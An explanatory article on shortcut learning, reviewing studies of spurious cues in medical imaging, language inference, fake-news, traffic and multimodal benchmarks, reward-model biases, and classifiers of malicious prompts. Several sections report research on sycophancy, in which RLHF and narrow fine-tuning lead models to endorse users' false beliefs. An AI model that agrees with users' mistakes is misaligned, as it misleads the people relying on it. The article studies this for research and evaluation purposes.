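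This kind of test is an *input-ablation baseline*. The researcher removes the parts of the input a model would need to solve the task as intended, then trains a model on the rest. If accuracy is still clearly above chance, something in the remaining input predicts the label. The test requires a part of the input that should be irrelevant to the label, and many images have no such part. For those images, Erukude and colleagues propose filtering the whole image, for example with a Fourier transform, because filters affect the visible content and the hidden background signal differently.

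A recent case from materials science shows that two models trained on the same measurements can rely on different cues. Radar Digital's *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates* describes a study that Redad Mehdi and colleagues at Case Western Reserve University published in *Communications Materials* on October 19, 2026. They built two networks to estimate the proportions of two crystal phases in a titanium alloy from its X-ray diffraction pattern. They pretrained both on ordinary photographs and one also on simulated diffraction patterns, then trained both on the same 250 experimental patterns. Both were highly accurate in conventional tests, but the network pretrained only on photographs relied on background texture and pixel noise, while the other used the diffraction peaks, which reflect the crystal structure.

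The evidence for this came from robustness tests and attention maps, which are heat maps like those used in the COVID-19 studies. However, *SPEAR* (2026), a paper on explaining models of materials data, reports that explanations often highlight the wrong part of a measurement or simply follow the strength of the signal. A map that highlights the background is therefore a reason to test it, and the robustness tests make the conclusion about the first network convincing.

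### Treatment that follows the diagnosis

A collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, is an emergency that doctors often treat by inserting a tube into the chest to let the air out. Patients may have more X-rays while the tube is in place, and those images are also labeled "pneumothorax". *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI, 2025) uses this case to explain how a good benchmark score can mislead. A model that relies on the tube identifies patients whom doctors have already diagnosed, but it can miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

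Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues measured the effect in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019). A network trained on the NIH X-rays detected pneumothorax with an AUROC of 0.87. The AUROC was 0.94 when they counted only the pneumothorax patients with a chest tube, and 0.77 when they counted only those without one. The dataset's labels do not record tubes, so someone had to look through the pneumothorax images and mark the tubes to make this comparison possible.

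Testing the model at another hospital might not have exposed this shortcut. Doctors everywhere treat a collapsed lung with a tube, so the correlation and the overall score would probably hold there too. The dataset and the intended use differ in the stage of a patient's care at which the model receives the image.

### Annotators who write the examples

In *natural language inference*, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The task became a standard test of language understanding in the 2010s, after researchers paid online workers to write hundreds of thousands of examples. For the Stanford dataset SNLI, each worker saw a photo's caption and wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the scene, one that might be true and one that was definitely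 false.

The workers fell into habits, such as negating something to write a false sentence or replacing a specific word with a general one ("dog" with "animal") to write a true one. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Judging whether a hypothesis follows from a premise should require seeing the premise, yet the classifier was right about 67% of the time on SNLI and 53% on MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied sources. Always choosing the most common label would have been right about 34% and 35% of the time. Three of the leading models of the day, which did see the premise, scored about 15 points lower on the SNLI test examples that the classifier got wrong than on the full test.

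Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the same kind of baseline on ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, and on six of them it did better than always guessing the most common label. Some of the ten datasets were made by having people judge existing sentences, and others were converted automatically from different tasks. The problem was therefore wider than SNLI and could have sources other than workers inventing sentences.

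A hypothesis-only baseline cannot detect a shortcut that depends on both the premise and the hypothesis. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tested whether models use one such shortcut, answering "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. This rule correctly predicts that "the judge smiled and left" entails "the judge smiled", but wrongly predicts that "the judge was thanked by the lawyer" entails "the judge thanked the lawyer". The rule usually works in MultiNLI's training set, where it gives the right answer for about 2,200 examples and the wrong answer for about 260.

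McCoy and colleagues wrote a test set, HANS, in which word overlap between the premise and hypothesis did not predict the answer. BERT, then one of the strongest language models, scored about 84% on MultiNLI. On the HANS examples where the words overlapped but the hypothesis did not follow, it was right less than 20% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. When the researchers added similar examples to the training data, BERT did much better on HANS, so it had been capable of learning the distinction. These results are for older models, but benchmarks for today's language models have their own shortcuts. The hypothesis-only baseline remains in use because it is easy to run and doesn't require a theory of what the cue might be.

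### Classes that came from different places

In the COVID-19 collections, each class came from its own source, a flaw that also appears outside medicine. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) audited a popular dataset for detecting fake news, on which published classifiers regularly exceed 99% accuracy. Its 21,417 real articles all come from Reuters, while its 23,481 fake ones come from outlets that fact-checking organisations had flagged. A classifier could therefore succeed by recognising Reuters articles, without learning anything about truth.

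The audit measured performance by the F1 score, which combines *precision* (the share of articles called fake that are fake) with *recall* (the share of fake articles that the classifier identifies) and has a maximum of 1. Verma first used only the "subject" field that comes with each article. The F1 score was 1.000, because no subject label occurs in both classes. The agency's name is also a cue, appearing in the text of 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. In a simple random split, 19.4% of the test articles were exact copies of training articles.

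After these giveaways were removed, the score of a simple linear classifier that had never seen the subject field fell only from 0.994 to 0.981. Verma then deleted the 1,000 words that the classifier weighted most heavily, and it still scored 0.926. Among those words, "said" and the names of weekdays pointed to real news, while "video" and "getty", from a photo agency's credits, pointed to fake news. The score stayed high because the classifier had learned a news agency's house style, which runs through the whole text. With headlines alone, the classifier scored 0.927.

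Verma tested whether the learned rule would carry over to articles from later dates and to articles about different subjects, using the best linear classifier and DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model. Both tests contained far fewer fake articles than the training data, which lowers F1 even if a model distinguishes the classes as well as before. The columns marked "adjusted" therefore give the score after restoring the original share of fake articles.

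| Test articles | Share fake | Linear, F1 | Linear, adjusted | DistilBERT, F1 | DistilBERT, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 46.1% | 0.991 | 0.991 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Later dates | 11.3% | 0.977 | 0.991 | 0.992 | 0.999 |
| Different subjects | 11.9% | 0.807 | 0.943 | 0.259 | 0.689 |

On the new subjects, the linear classifier caught 95% of the fake articles and wrongly flagged about 5.5% of the real ones. If 119 of 1,000 articles are fake, those rates give 113 correct alarms and 48 false ones, a precision of 70%. If 461 are fake, the same rates give 438 correct alarms and about 29 false ones, a precision of 94%. Most of the linear classifier's apparent collapse comes from this difference in the share of fake articles, but the adjusted figure of 0.943 still shows a smaller, real loss.

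DistilBERT's performance fell much more on the new subjects, where it labeled almost every article fake. Even the best possible threshold for its scores would have raised its F1 only to 0.80. Yet it was the better model on the random split, and it scored 0.9995 on the validation articles, which cover the training subjects and are held out for choosing between versions of a model. The usual procedure therefore did not reveal the problem. Testing on later dates did not reveal it either, presumably because house styles changed little over the period.

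Finally, Verma trained models on the whole dataset and tested them on LIAR, a collection of short political statements rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. AUROC was between 0.54 and 0.57, and none of the models was as accurate as calling every statement real. The models had therefore learned little that helps with LIAR, but this doesn't settle whether they relied on shortcuts. The statements average 18 words and the articles 415, so the format changed along with the source. Judging a claim also usually takes evidence from outside the text, so even a model without shortcuts might do poorly on a single sentence. A fairer test would use true and false articles from the same publishers, for instance by including retracted ones.

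Network traffic datasets have similar problems. Security staff want to know which app or malware produced a stream of traffic. Encryption hides the content, so classifiers work from what remains visible, including the addresses and technical fields in each packet's header. Researchers record this traffic in particular places with particular machines. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, ranked the header fields of 19 public datasets by how much information they carry about the label. Internet addresses and port numbers, which identify the communicating machines and programs, were consistently near the top. They then set these fields to zero in two datasets from each of three tasks. The table gives the accuracy of NetMamba, a pretrained network for traffic data, and of a decision tree.

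| Dataset | Task | NetMamba, all fields | NetMamba, no addresses or ports | Tree, all fields | Tree, no addresses or ports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrossNet2021 | Apps | 94.7% | 92.1% | 89.4% | 87.9% |
| CSTNET-TLS1.3 | Apps | 98.9% | 97.3% | 97.0% | 95.6% |
| ISCXVPN2016 | VPN traffic | 88.5% | 83.1% | 91.3% | 85.9% |
| SurfsharkVPN | VPN traffic | 96.2% | 94.1% | 96.6% | 95.8% |
| USTC-TFC2016 | Malware | 98.0% | 96.6% | 98.1% | 96.5% |
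| Ransomware | Malware | 39.1% | 28.7% | 38.1% | 27.2% |

Accuracy fell in every case, by between 1 and 11 points. Results for the other suspected shortcuts were less consistent. In Wang and colleagues' figures, zeroing the server name, which a device sends when it opens an encrypted connection, raised NetMamba's accuracy on three of the six datasets, although they write that removing it consistently lowered accuracy. Zeroing the numbers that keep packets in order lowered NetMamba's accuracy on SurfsharkVPN by more than 10 points and the decision tree's by only 1.4, so the two models used the same data differently.

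These figures measure how much a field contributes within one dataset, not whether it would mislead a model elsewhere, because the test traffic came from the same recordings as the training traffic. An address, for example, may be a good cue in a factory where addresses never change. Wang and colleagues did compare the size of the TCP window (how much data a receiver is ready to accept) across two settings, using traffic from the same apps on a fast, stable network and on a slow one that lost packets. On a measure that is zero for identical distributions, window size differed by 2.36 between the networks and packet length by only 0.06. A classifier that depends on window size is therefore likely to have trouble when the connection gets worse.

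### What an audit can establish

Isolating a cue and hiding it test different things. If the cue alone predicts the label, a model could use it, but a model that sees the full input might still rely on something else. If hiding the cue lowers the score, the model was using information from it, though perhaps legitimate information. If the score stays the same, the model may still have been using the cue, because another may have taken its place. Removing the name of Reuters lowered the linear classifier's score by only half a point, since the rest of the agency's style was still there. The best evidence comes from changing the correlation between cue and label while keeping everything else the same, as in the photoacoustic experiment, but most datasets have no second collection that would let researchers do this.

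A careful audit can show that a dataset supports a shortcut and that certain models use it, but it is weak evidence of how common such datasets are. Suppose that a hundred teams each audit a dataset, ten find a shortcut, and only those ten publish. Every published audit would report a failure, although only one in ten audits found a shortcut. Researchers also tend to pick datasets that already look suspicious, such as a fake news collection on which models score almost perfectly.

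Studies that apply one test to many datasets come closer to estimating how common the problem is. On six of ten inference datasets, a hypothesis-only model did better than always guessing the most common label, and all six traffic datasets had informative addresses. However, each group comes from a single field, and the researchers chose the datasets for convenience or to cover several tasks. They also counted datasets in which a cue carries information, and there will be more of these than datasets whose models fail in use. Estimating how often models fail for this reason would require a random sample of datasets, drawn before anyone knew the results, and test data from the places where people use the models.

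## Do language models learn shortcuts from their training text and human feedback?

BERT, the language model that failed on word overlap in the previous section, was pretrained on general text by its developers and then fine-tuned by researchers, who trained it further on labeled examples of one task. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2024) reviews the shortcuts found in such models, mostly ones with fewer than a billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Besides the negation and word-overlap cues described earlier, these models relied on the usual position of the answer in a passage and on writing style. The standard BERT model lost more than 20% of its accuracy on out-of-distribution tests.

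Most people now write instructions for a large general model instead of fine-tuning a small one. Developers train these large models in several stages, on text, example answers and human judgements. A model can learn shortcuts at any of these stages, so there is no single dataset to audit.

### What takes the place of the label

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the input is the text so far and the label is the next token in that text, so nobody has to assign labels. The loss is −ln P(next token | text so far), which is small when the model gave the right token a high probability. The joint distribution of inputs and labels is how often each context and next token occur together in the collected text, so any habit of the writers can become a cue.

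In fine-tuning, the input is a prompt and the label is a whole response written by a person or another model. The loss is the same as in pretraining, but the dataset is far smaller. Developers often build it by inserting examples into a few fixed templates, so the template can correlate with the answer.

In preference training, raters see a prompt with two responses and choose the better one. The label is their choice. Developers fit a *reward model* r, which gives each response a score, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula that *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) sets out:

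P(raters prefer a to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Developers then train the language model to write responses that score highly. Any trait that is more common in chosen responses than in rejected ones, such as greater length, can raise the score.

Even the examples in a prompt can introduce bias, although they don't change the model's weights. Du and colleagues describe tests in which GPT-3, a large model from 2020, favoured some answers because of how often or where they appeared among the prompt's examples.

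### Sentence patterns that go with a subject

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models associate a prompt's grammar with its subject area. They describe grammar as a sequence of parts of speech, so "Where is Paris located?" and "Where is Paris undefined?" have the same pattern. A model that answers "France" to both may be responding to the pattern.

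For a controlled test, they fine-tuned OLMo-2, an open family of language models, on 21,606 examples built from Wikipedia facts, such as a person's birthplace or a film's director. Each kind of fact had its own sentence pattern. The wording was neutral ("is generally understood to have a fundamental association with"), so the pattern was the main clue to the subject. They then prompted the models for the same facts in other ways. The table shows the share of responses that contained the original answer.

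| Parameters | Training wording | Same pattern, opposite meaning | Paraphrase | Pattern from another subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 93% | 90% | 53% | 42% |
| 7 billion | 92% | 90% | 75% | 51% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 93% | 84% | 40% |

Reversing the meaning barely changed performance, while using another subject's pattern lowered it by 41 to 54 points. Paraphrasing lowered the smallest model's performance nearly as much, so that model may only have needed familiar wording. The largest model handled paraphrases but still failed on the borrowed patterns, which suggests that it relied on the pattern itself.

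The neutral wording weakens the result, though. If the question is only what Paris has "an association with", France is one of many reasonable answers, and the sentence pattern helps show which one the designers want. The experiment therefore shows that models readily learn such a cue, but it is weaker evidence on whether the cue would override a clear question.

Shaib and colleagues also tested finished models on tasks from FlanV2, a fine-tuning collection built from templates. One task was to judge the sentiment of tweets. When they replaced some of the template's words with synonyms, OLMo-2 7B was right 85% of the time in templates that counted as familiar and 48% of the time in the others. GPT-4o, a commercial model from 2024, fell from 69% to 36%, while Llama 4 Maverick scored 33% in both. They call the GPT-4o and Llama results speculative because they couldn't confirm that either model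 was trained on FlanV2. They did not test reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering.

The way they sorted the templates is also a problem. A template counted as familiar if the model had answered correctly with its original wording. Whatever the reason, a model will tend to do better with synonyms in those templates too, so some drop was almost bound to appear.

### Broad pretraining and narrow fine-tuning

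Better pretraining reduced reliance on some older shortcuts more than methods designed to do so. Du and colleagues report that RoBERTa, which is about BERT's size but was pretrained differently, was about 20 points more accurate than BERT on HANS, the word-overlap test. BERT models trained specifically to avoid shortcuts stayed below 70%, where guessing gives 50%, and RoBERTa could beat them with ordinary fine-tuning.

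The review also describes an experiment that separates the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning. A larger RoBERTa, with 355 million parameters, resisted the word-overlap rule when prompted with the task without any task-specific training. As researchers fine-tuned it on more inference examples, it came to rely on the rule. A plausible explanation is that word overlap is a poor guide to meaning in general text but a good one in the inference dataset. GPT-3, given a few examples in its prompt, did slightly worse than fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on the ordinary tests but better on most of the out-of-distribution ones. It was still much more accurate on HANS examples that fit the overlap rule than on those that contradict it.

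An instruction can also specify whether colour or shape matters when the training examples cannot, for instance because every square is red and every heart is blue. Models do not always use this information. In one study that Du and colleagues cite, GPT-3 and a smaller model learned just as quickly from irrelevant or misleading instructions as from good ones. Both models are several generations old, so this is weak evidence about how current models treat instructions.

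Narrow fine-tuning can teach a model a shortcut from very little data, about 20 examples in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026). In each example, a user correctly proposed the greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirmed it, so the data fit "check the arithmetic" and "agree with the user" equally well. After fine-tuning, the models accepted wrong answers 77.6% of the time on average. Africa and Mani excluded runs in which fine-tuning had failed to produce this behaviour, so the figure measures only how strong the behaviour was when it formed.

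### Training a learned shortcut further

In the same experiment, Africa and Mani also built a shortcut into restaurant reviews by keeping only positive reviews that mentioned ambiance and negative ones that did not. They fine-tuned models on 2,019 of these reviews to rate sentiment from 0 to 4, then tested them on 4,279 reviews that broke the pattern, such as negative reviews that mentioned ambiance.

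On average, 40.3% of the ratings followed the ambiance pattern. That is a substantial shortcut, but the models could have relied on it even more, because the cue was perfect in training and they could have ignored the rest of the review. They had presumably learned from pretraining what praise and complaints look like, which would have limited the shortcut.

The next step was *consistency training*, which teaches a model to give similar outputs across related inputs or repeated attempts. Developers like it because it needs few or no human labels. Africa and Mani tried seven methods. In five, the model answered new prompts, the method selected, revised or scored the answers, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the result. One of these kept whichever of three answers the model had assigned the highest probability. The other two trained the model to respond to a prompt containing a misleading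 cue as it would to the same prompt without the cue, matching either its outputs or its internal activations.

Overall, the ambiance shortcut weakened in 86 of 173 runs, about what coin flips would give. This total combines two rather different results:

| Model size | Runs in which the shortcut weakened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 20 billion parameters | 77 of 163 | Five models, up to five random seeds each |
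| 70 billion parameters | 9 of 10 | Two models, one random seed |

In the smaller models, the five methods based on self-generated answers changed the shortcut by less than 4 points on average. Matching activations strengthened it by 9.5 points and matching outputs weakened it by 13.2, but results varied so much that neither change was statistically reliable. In the 70-billion-parameter models, the shortcut fell by 25.5 points on average. This could mean that larger models recover more easily, but the result comes from a single seed and needs repeating.

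Unsurprisingly, consistency alone did little for the smaller models. A model that rates reviews by ambiance can do so on every attempt, and its own answers contain no new information about which cue was wrong.

The habit of agreeing with users usually became stronger, and it weakened in only 43 of 174 runs. It grew by an average of 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which had only been pretrained, but hardly changed (−0.2) in the version already tuned to follow instructions. Earlier training on instructions and feedback therefore seems to have protected the model. Yet when Africa and Mani used an external reward model to choose among a model's answers, agreement fell in only 2 of 20 runs, although the average increase was just 1.5 points.

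### What reward models reward

Training against a reward model can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong habit. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised form of this training, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It changes the probability of each response according to

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(βr)

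where r is the reward and β is the strength of the optimisation. Suppose a model writes long and short answers equally often, the two are equally good, and raters choose the long one 60% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives long answers an extra reward of ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. With β = 1, the model writes long answers 60% of the time, just as the raters would choose. With β = 5 the share is 88%, and with β = 10 it is 98%.

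Response length seems to be one such shortcut. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that raters choose longer responses disproportionately often and that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight skew towards length. Formatting is another cue. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* treats the number of paragraphs as a possible bias, and *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examines lists. The latter compares a cue's correlation with human choices in the training data to its correlation with the reward model's choices between responses altered to differ in that cue. If the second correlation were much stronger, the reward model would have exaggerated the raters' preference.

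Reward models' scores can also depend on which language models a response resembles. In every reward model it tested, *One Bias After Another* (2026) found weak but statistically significant correlations between the reward and how typical a response was of a particular model family. Responses from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families are common in public preference datasets, which might explain why their style affects the score.

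Removing a cue such as length can make a reward model less accurate, because longer answers are sometimes better. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a test of two corrections for length. Both made rewards less dependent on length, but they also made the reward model worse at predicting human preferences, and it failed more than twice as often on prompts where raters favoured the longer answer. The paper itself argues that suppressing one cue may redirect optimisation to others, most likely agreement with the user or a confident tone.

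Agreement differs from length because the label itself is wrong when raters prefer a response for agreeing with a mistaken user. A reward model that predicts this label perfectly has made no statistical error, and more ratings from the same people would not help, as with the biased ratings of job candidates described earlier. Shapira and colleagues define *sycophancy* as endorsing a false belief the user has expressed or implied. They show that weak optimisation increases sycophancy if responses that agree with the user have a higher average reward than responses that correct the user.

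Most agreeing responses can be favored over a correction without producing that gap. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses beat a correction 55% of the time, and the tenth is so absurd that it wins only 5% of the time. The average log-odds of agreement winning are 0.9 × 0.20 − 0.1 × 2.94 ≈ −0.11, so agreement has the lower average reward.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above a correction. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief or an objection such as "Are you sure?". For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with the reward models. Corrections had the higher average score on most prompts, but agreement scored higher on roughly 30 to 40% of them.

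They then tested whether these scores predict behaviour. A language model wrote several responses to each prompt, and they kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of responses increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement earned a higher reward and fell on the others. They had sorted the prompts using responses from a different language model, so the result does not depend on one model's phrasing. The test covers open reward models, and commercial developers may use others with different biases.

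### Answering questions about a missing image

Some of the evidence about more recent models comes from multimodal benchmarks, which test models with questions about images. Withholding the image and giving the model only the text is a counterpart to the hypothesis-only baseline. *MMGist* (2026) reports that text alone gave 66.7% accuracy on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which covers university subjects. Models can answer some questions from clues in the wording or options, and others from what they already know. For example, a question in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) asks for the colour of a sidewalk, and grey is a good guess.

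A model may answer a visual question without the image by using patterns in the benchmark's wording or by using general knowledge. Only the first is a shortcut created by a flaw in the dataset, though a question that can be answered from general knowledge alone doesn't test vision either. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) separates the two by training a text-only model on part of a benchmark's questions and testing it on the rest. This training raised accuracy by 17.9 points on VSI-Bench and 13.1 on CV-Bench, both built from templates. Training helped little on MMMU, yet GPT-4o could answer 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions without the image. MMMU therefore seems to depend more on knowledge than on repeated patterns in its questions.

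In *MIRAGE*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested leading models of late 2025 on six benchmarks and report that the models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy on average when the images were missing. This ratio doesn't correct for guessing. On a yes-or-no test, a model that scores 70% with images would keep 71% of its accuracy by flipping a coin. The table uses the paper's counts for three of the benchmarks. Its last column subtracts the score expected from random guessing (20% on the first two benchmarks, 25% on MMMU-Pro) from the accuracies with and without images.

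| Model | Benchmark | With image | Without image | Share kept | Share kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | MicroVQA (microscopy) | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
| GPT-5.1 | MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| GPT-5.1 | MMMU-Pro (university subjects) | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | MicroVQA | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | MedXpertQA-MM | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |
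| Gemini 3 Pro | MMMU-Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 35% |

The text still helps models a good deal, though less than the headline result suggests, and it helps Gemini 3 Pro much less than GPT-5.1. A model that scores well without the image may still use the image when it has one. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro or Gemini 2.5 Pro had answered correctly without the image, which left about a quarter of each benchmark. With images, GPT-5.1 scored 67.1% and Gemini 3 Pro 72.8% on the remaining MMMU-Pro questions, so both were clearly using the images. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, their scores fell to 15.4% and 23.2%. These low scores may exaggerate the weakness, because the filter also removes questions that models guessed correctly by luck and keeps questions whose wording points to a wrong answer.

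Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 did worse in 23 of the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro when they told it the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without saying so. They suspect that the model uses hidden patterns in the questions only when it responds as though an image were present, but they did not examine the mechanism. Benchmark makers who screen questions by asking a model to guess may therefore miss some that can be answered from the text alone.

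A small model can find such patterns if it trains on them. Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on the public training questions of ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, without the images. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading multimodal models in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average, though the radiologists, unlike the model, had not practised on hundreds of thousands of similar questions. The result shows that the benchmark is flawed, but not that the larger models exploited the flaw.

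Careful construction can remove much of this bias. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) examined benchmarks that test whether a model recognises unanswerable questions about images. In four subsets of existing benchmarks, the question text alone identified the unanswerable items with an AUROC between 0.84 and 1.00, in some cases because those items came from standard templates. On the paper's own test set, the AUROC was 0.48, about the same as guessing. *VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese benchmark, classified only 185 of its 2,548 questions as answerable from the text. *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025) reports that its radiology questions also reveal much less about their answers than older ones do. Editing an existing benchmark can help too. A fine-tuned model without access to the images scored 44.7 on the original VSI-Bench and 32.0 on a revised version.

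## Why does a high score on held-out data not rule out a shortcut?

A held-out test measures a model's accuracy on new data from the same source as its training set. A shortcut works on such data by definition, so a model can score very well whether or not it has learned the intended feature. Testing on data from other sources helps, but the results are easy to misread.

### What a random split measures

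Unlike overfitting, a shortcut leaves no gap between the training score and the score on held-out data from the same collection. Of the 1,000 photographs of cows and camels, 900 show the animal on its usual background. If a developer shuffles them and sets 200 aside, those 200 will contain about 180 animals on the usual background and 20 on the other. The background rule then scores about 90% on both the training and the held-out photographs. The held-out score varies by a couple of points from one shuffle to the next, and a larger test set would only bring it closer to 90%.

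Developers can even end up selecting for a shortcut when they use held-out accuracy to choose a model. They often train several versions and keep the one with the best held-out score. In the earlier log-odds example, they would keep a version that relies on background over one that relies on shape.

### Many models with the same score

In the log-odds example, the shortcut is the better predictor, so every well-trained model should follow it. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this a structural failure in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on ink marks around lesions that doctors had judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photograph doesn't show, so even an ideal classifier would use the ink, and retraining on the same data would reproduce the defect.

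Their own subject is *underspecification*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many different models that perform about equally well on held-out data. With R(f) again standing for the risk on the training distribution, these models form the set

F* = {f : R(f) ≤ lowest achievable risk + ε}

where ε is a difference too small to matter. A held-out test can show that a model belongs to F*, but not which member of F* it is. One member may go by shape and another by background. The choice between them can depend on details such as the random seed, the number that fixes a model's initial weights and the order of its training examples.

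D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the idea with a textbook model of epidemics, which has a transmission rate β and an average duration of infection D. Early in an epidemic, the number of infections grows at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. The values β = 0.5 and D = 5 days give a growth rate of 0.3 per day, and so do β = 1.3 and D = 1 day. Both pairs fit the early data equally well, but about 23% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair and about 3% with the second.

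To look for the same problem in language models, the researchers pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times, changing only the random seed. The resulting 100 models identified whom a pronoun refers to with held-out accuracy between 96.0% and 96.5%. They differed more clearly on a *stress test*, which checks a specific behaviour that the held-out test does not cover. Its sentences mentioned a profession and another person. The meaning of each sentence settles the reference, but a model could rely on gender stereotypes instead. The researchers measured how much the pronoun's gender changed a model's answers for each profession, then correlated these effects with the share of women in each profession in the United States.

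The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across models. It was almost unrelated to accuracy (rank correlation 0.08, 95% confidence interval −0.13 to 0.29), so picking the most accurate model would not have found one that relied less on gender. All 100 models showed the correlation, which suggests that the data favoured the cue and the seed affected how strongly a model used it.

How much the seed matters depends on the shift. In another experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image network, ResNet-50, on ImageNet, a standard photograph collection. Held-out accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test images, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation 2.4 points, but on brightened versions the standard deviation was only 0.3 points. The sign of underspecification is the wide spread on pixelated images between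 copies with nearly the same held-out accuracy. The large drop in average accuracy is not itself a sign, because all 50 copies shared it. A larger network with much broader pretraining averaged 55.5% on the pixelated images, but its copies still differed more there than on the ordinary test.

A stress test of one model is therefore weak evidence about another trained with the same procedure. A developer who retrains a model with a new seed needs to repeat the test.

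### Holding out a whole dataset

When a dataset combines several sources, researchers can make the test harder by withholding an entire source from training. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) did this for classifiers that flag malicious prompts to language models. The benchmark contained about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, and 47% of the prompts were malicious. The main classifier was a linear model that took the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, as input.

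Fomin measured performance by AUC, which the medical studies call AUROC. Here it is the chance that the classifier scores a random malicious prompt higher than a random harmless one. In ordinary five-fold cross-validation, all the prompts are shuffled and divided into five parts, and each part is used to test a classifier trained on the other four. Every dataset therefore contributes to both training and testing. In *leave-one-dataset-out* evaluation, the classifier trains on all the datasets but one and is tested on the one left out.

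| Evaluation | AUC | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| Five-fold cross-validation | 0.996 | 4 in 1,000 |
| Held-out test sets from the same datasets | 0.997 | 3 in 1,000 |
| Leave one dataset out | 0.912 | 88 in 1,000 |

With activations from three other language models, the AUC also fell, and across all four the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

The composition of the benchmark explains part of the drop. Fomin merged two closely related datasets for this test, leaving 17, of which six contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones. In those eleven, any feature that identifies the dataset also gives the label, and a separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time. But there was still a gap of 12.5 points on five datasets that mixed both kinds of prompt, and the largest accuracy gap on a single dataset, 25.4 points, was on one that was half malicious.

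Shortcuts may not explain all of the drop. Withholding a dataset can remove every training example of a certain kind of prompt, and a classifier without shortcuts might struggle with those prompts too. The figure of 0.912 also pools scores from separately trained classifiers, because a dataset with only one class has no AUC. If some of those classifiers give systematically higher scores than others, the pooled figure falls even when each one ranks prompts well. Whatever the cause of the drop, a company that wants to screen prompts from a new source would learn more from leave-one-dataset-out evaluation than from cross-validation.

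### Accuracy on the line

Held-out accuracy looks like a better guide in image recognition studies that compare many more models on familiar and shifted data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on a test set from its training distribution against its accuracy on a shifted test set.

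They used a *probit* scale, which stretches the regions near 0% and 100%. The scale converts each accuracy to the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area below it, so 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. On this scale, the models often lay close to a straight line. The table gives R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
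|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, ten classes) | New photographs collected in a similar way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | New photographs collected in a similar way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | Cameras in other places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in other places | 63 | 0.536 |

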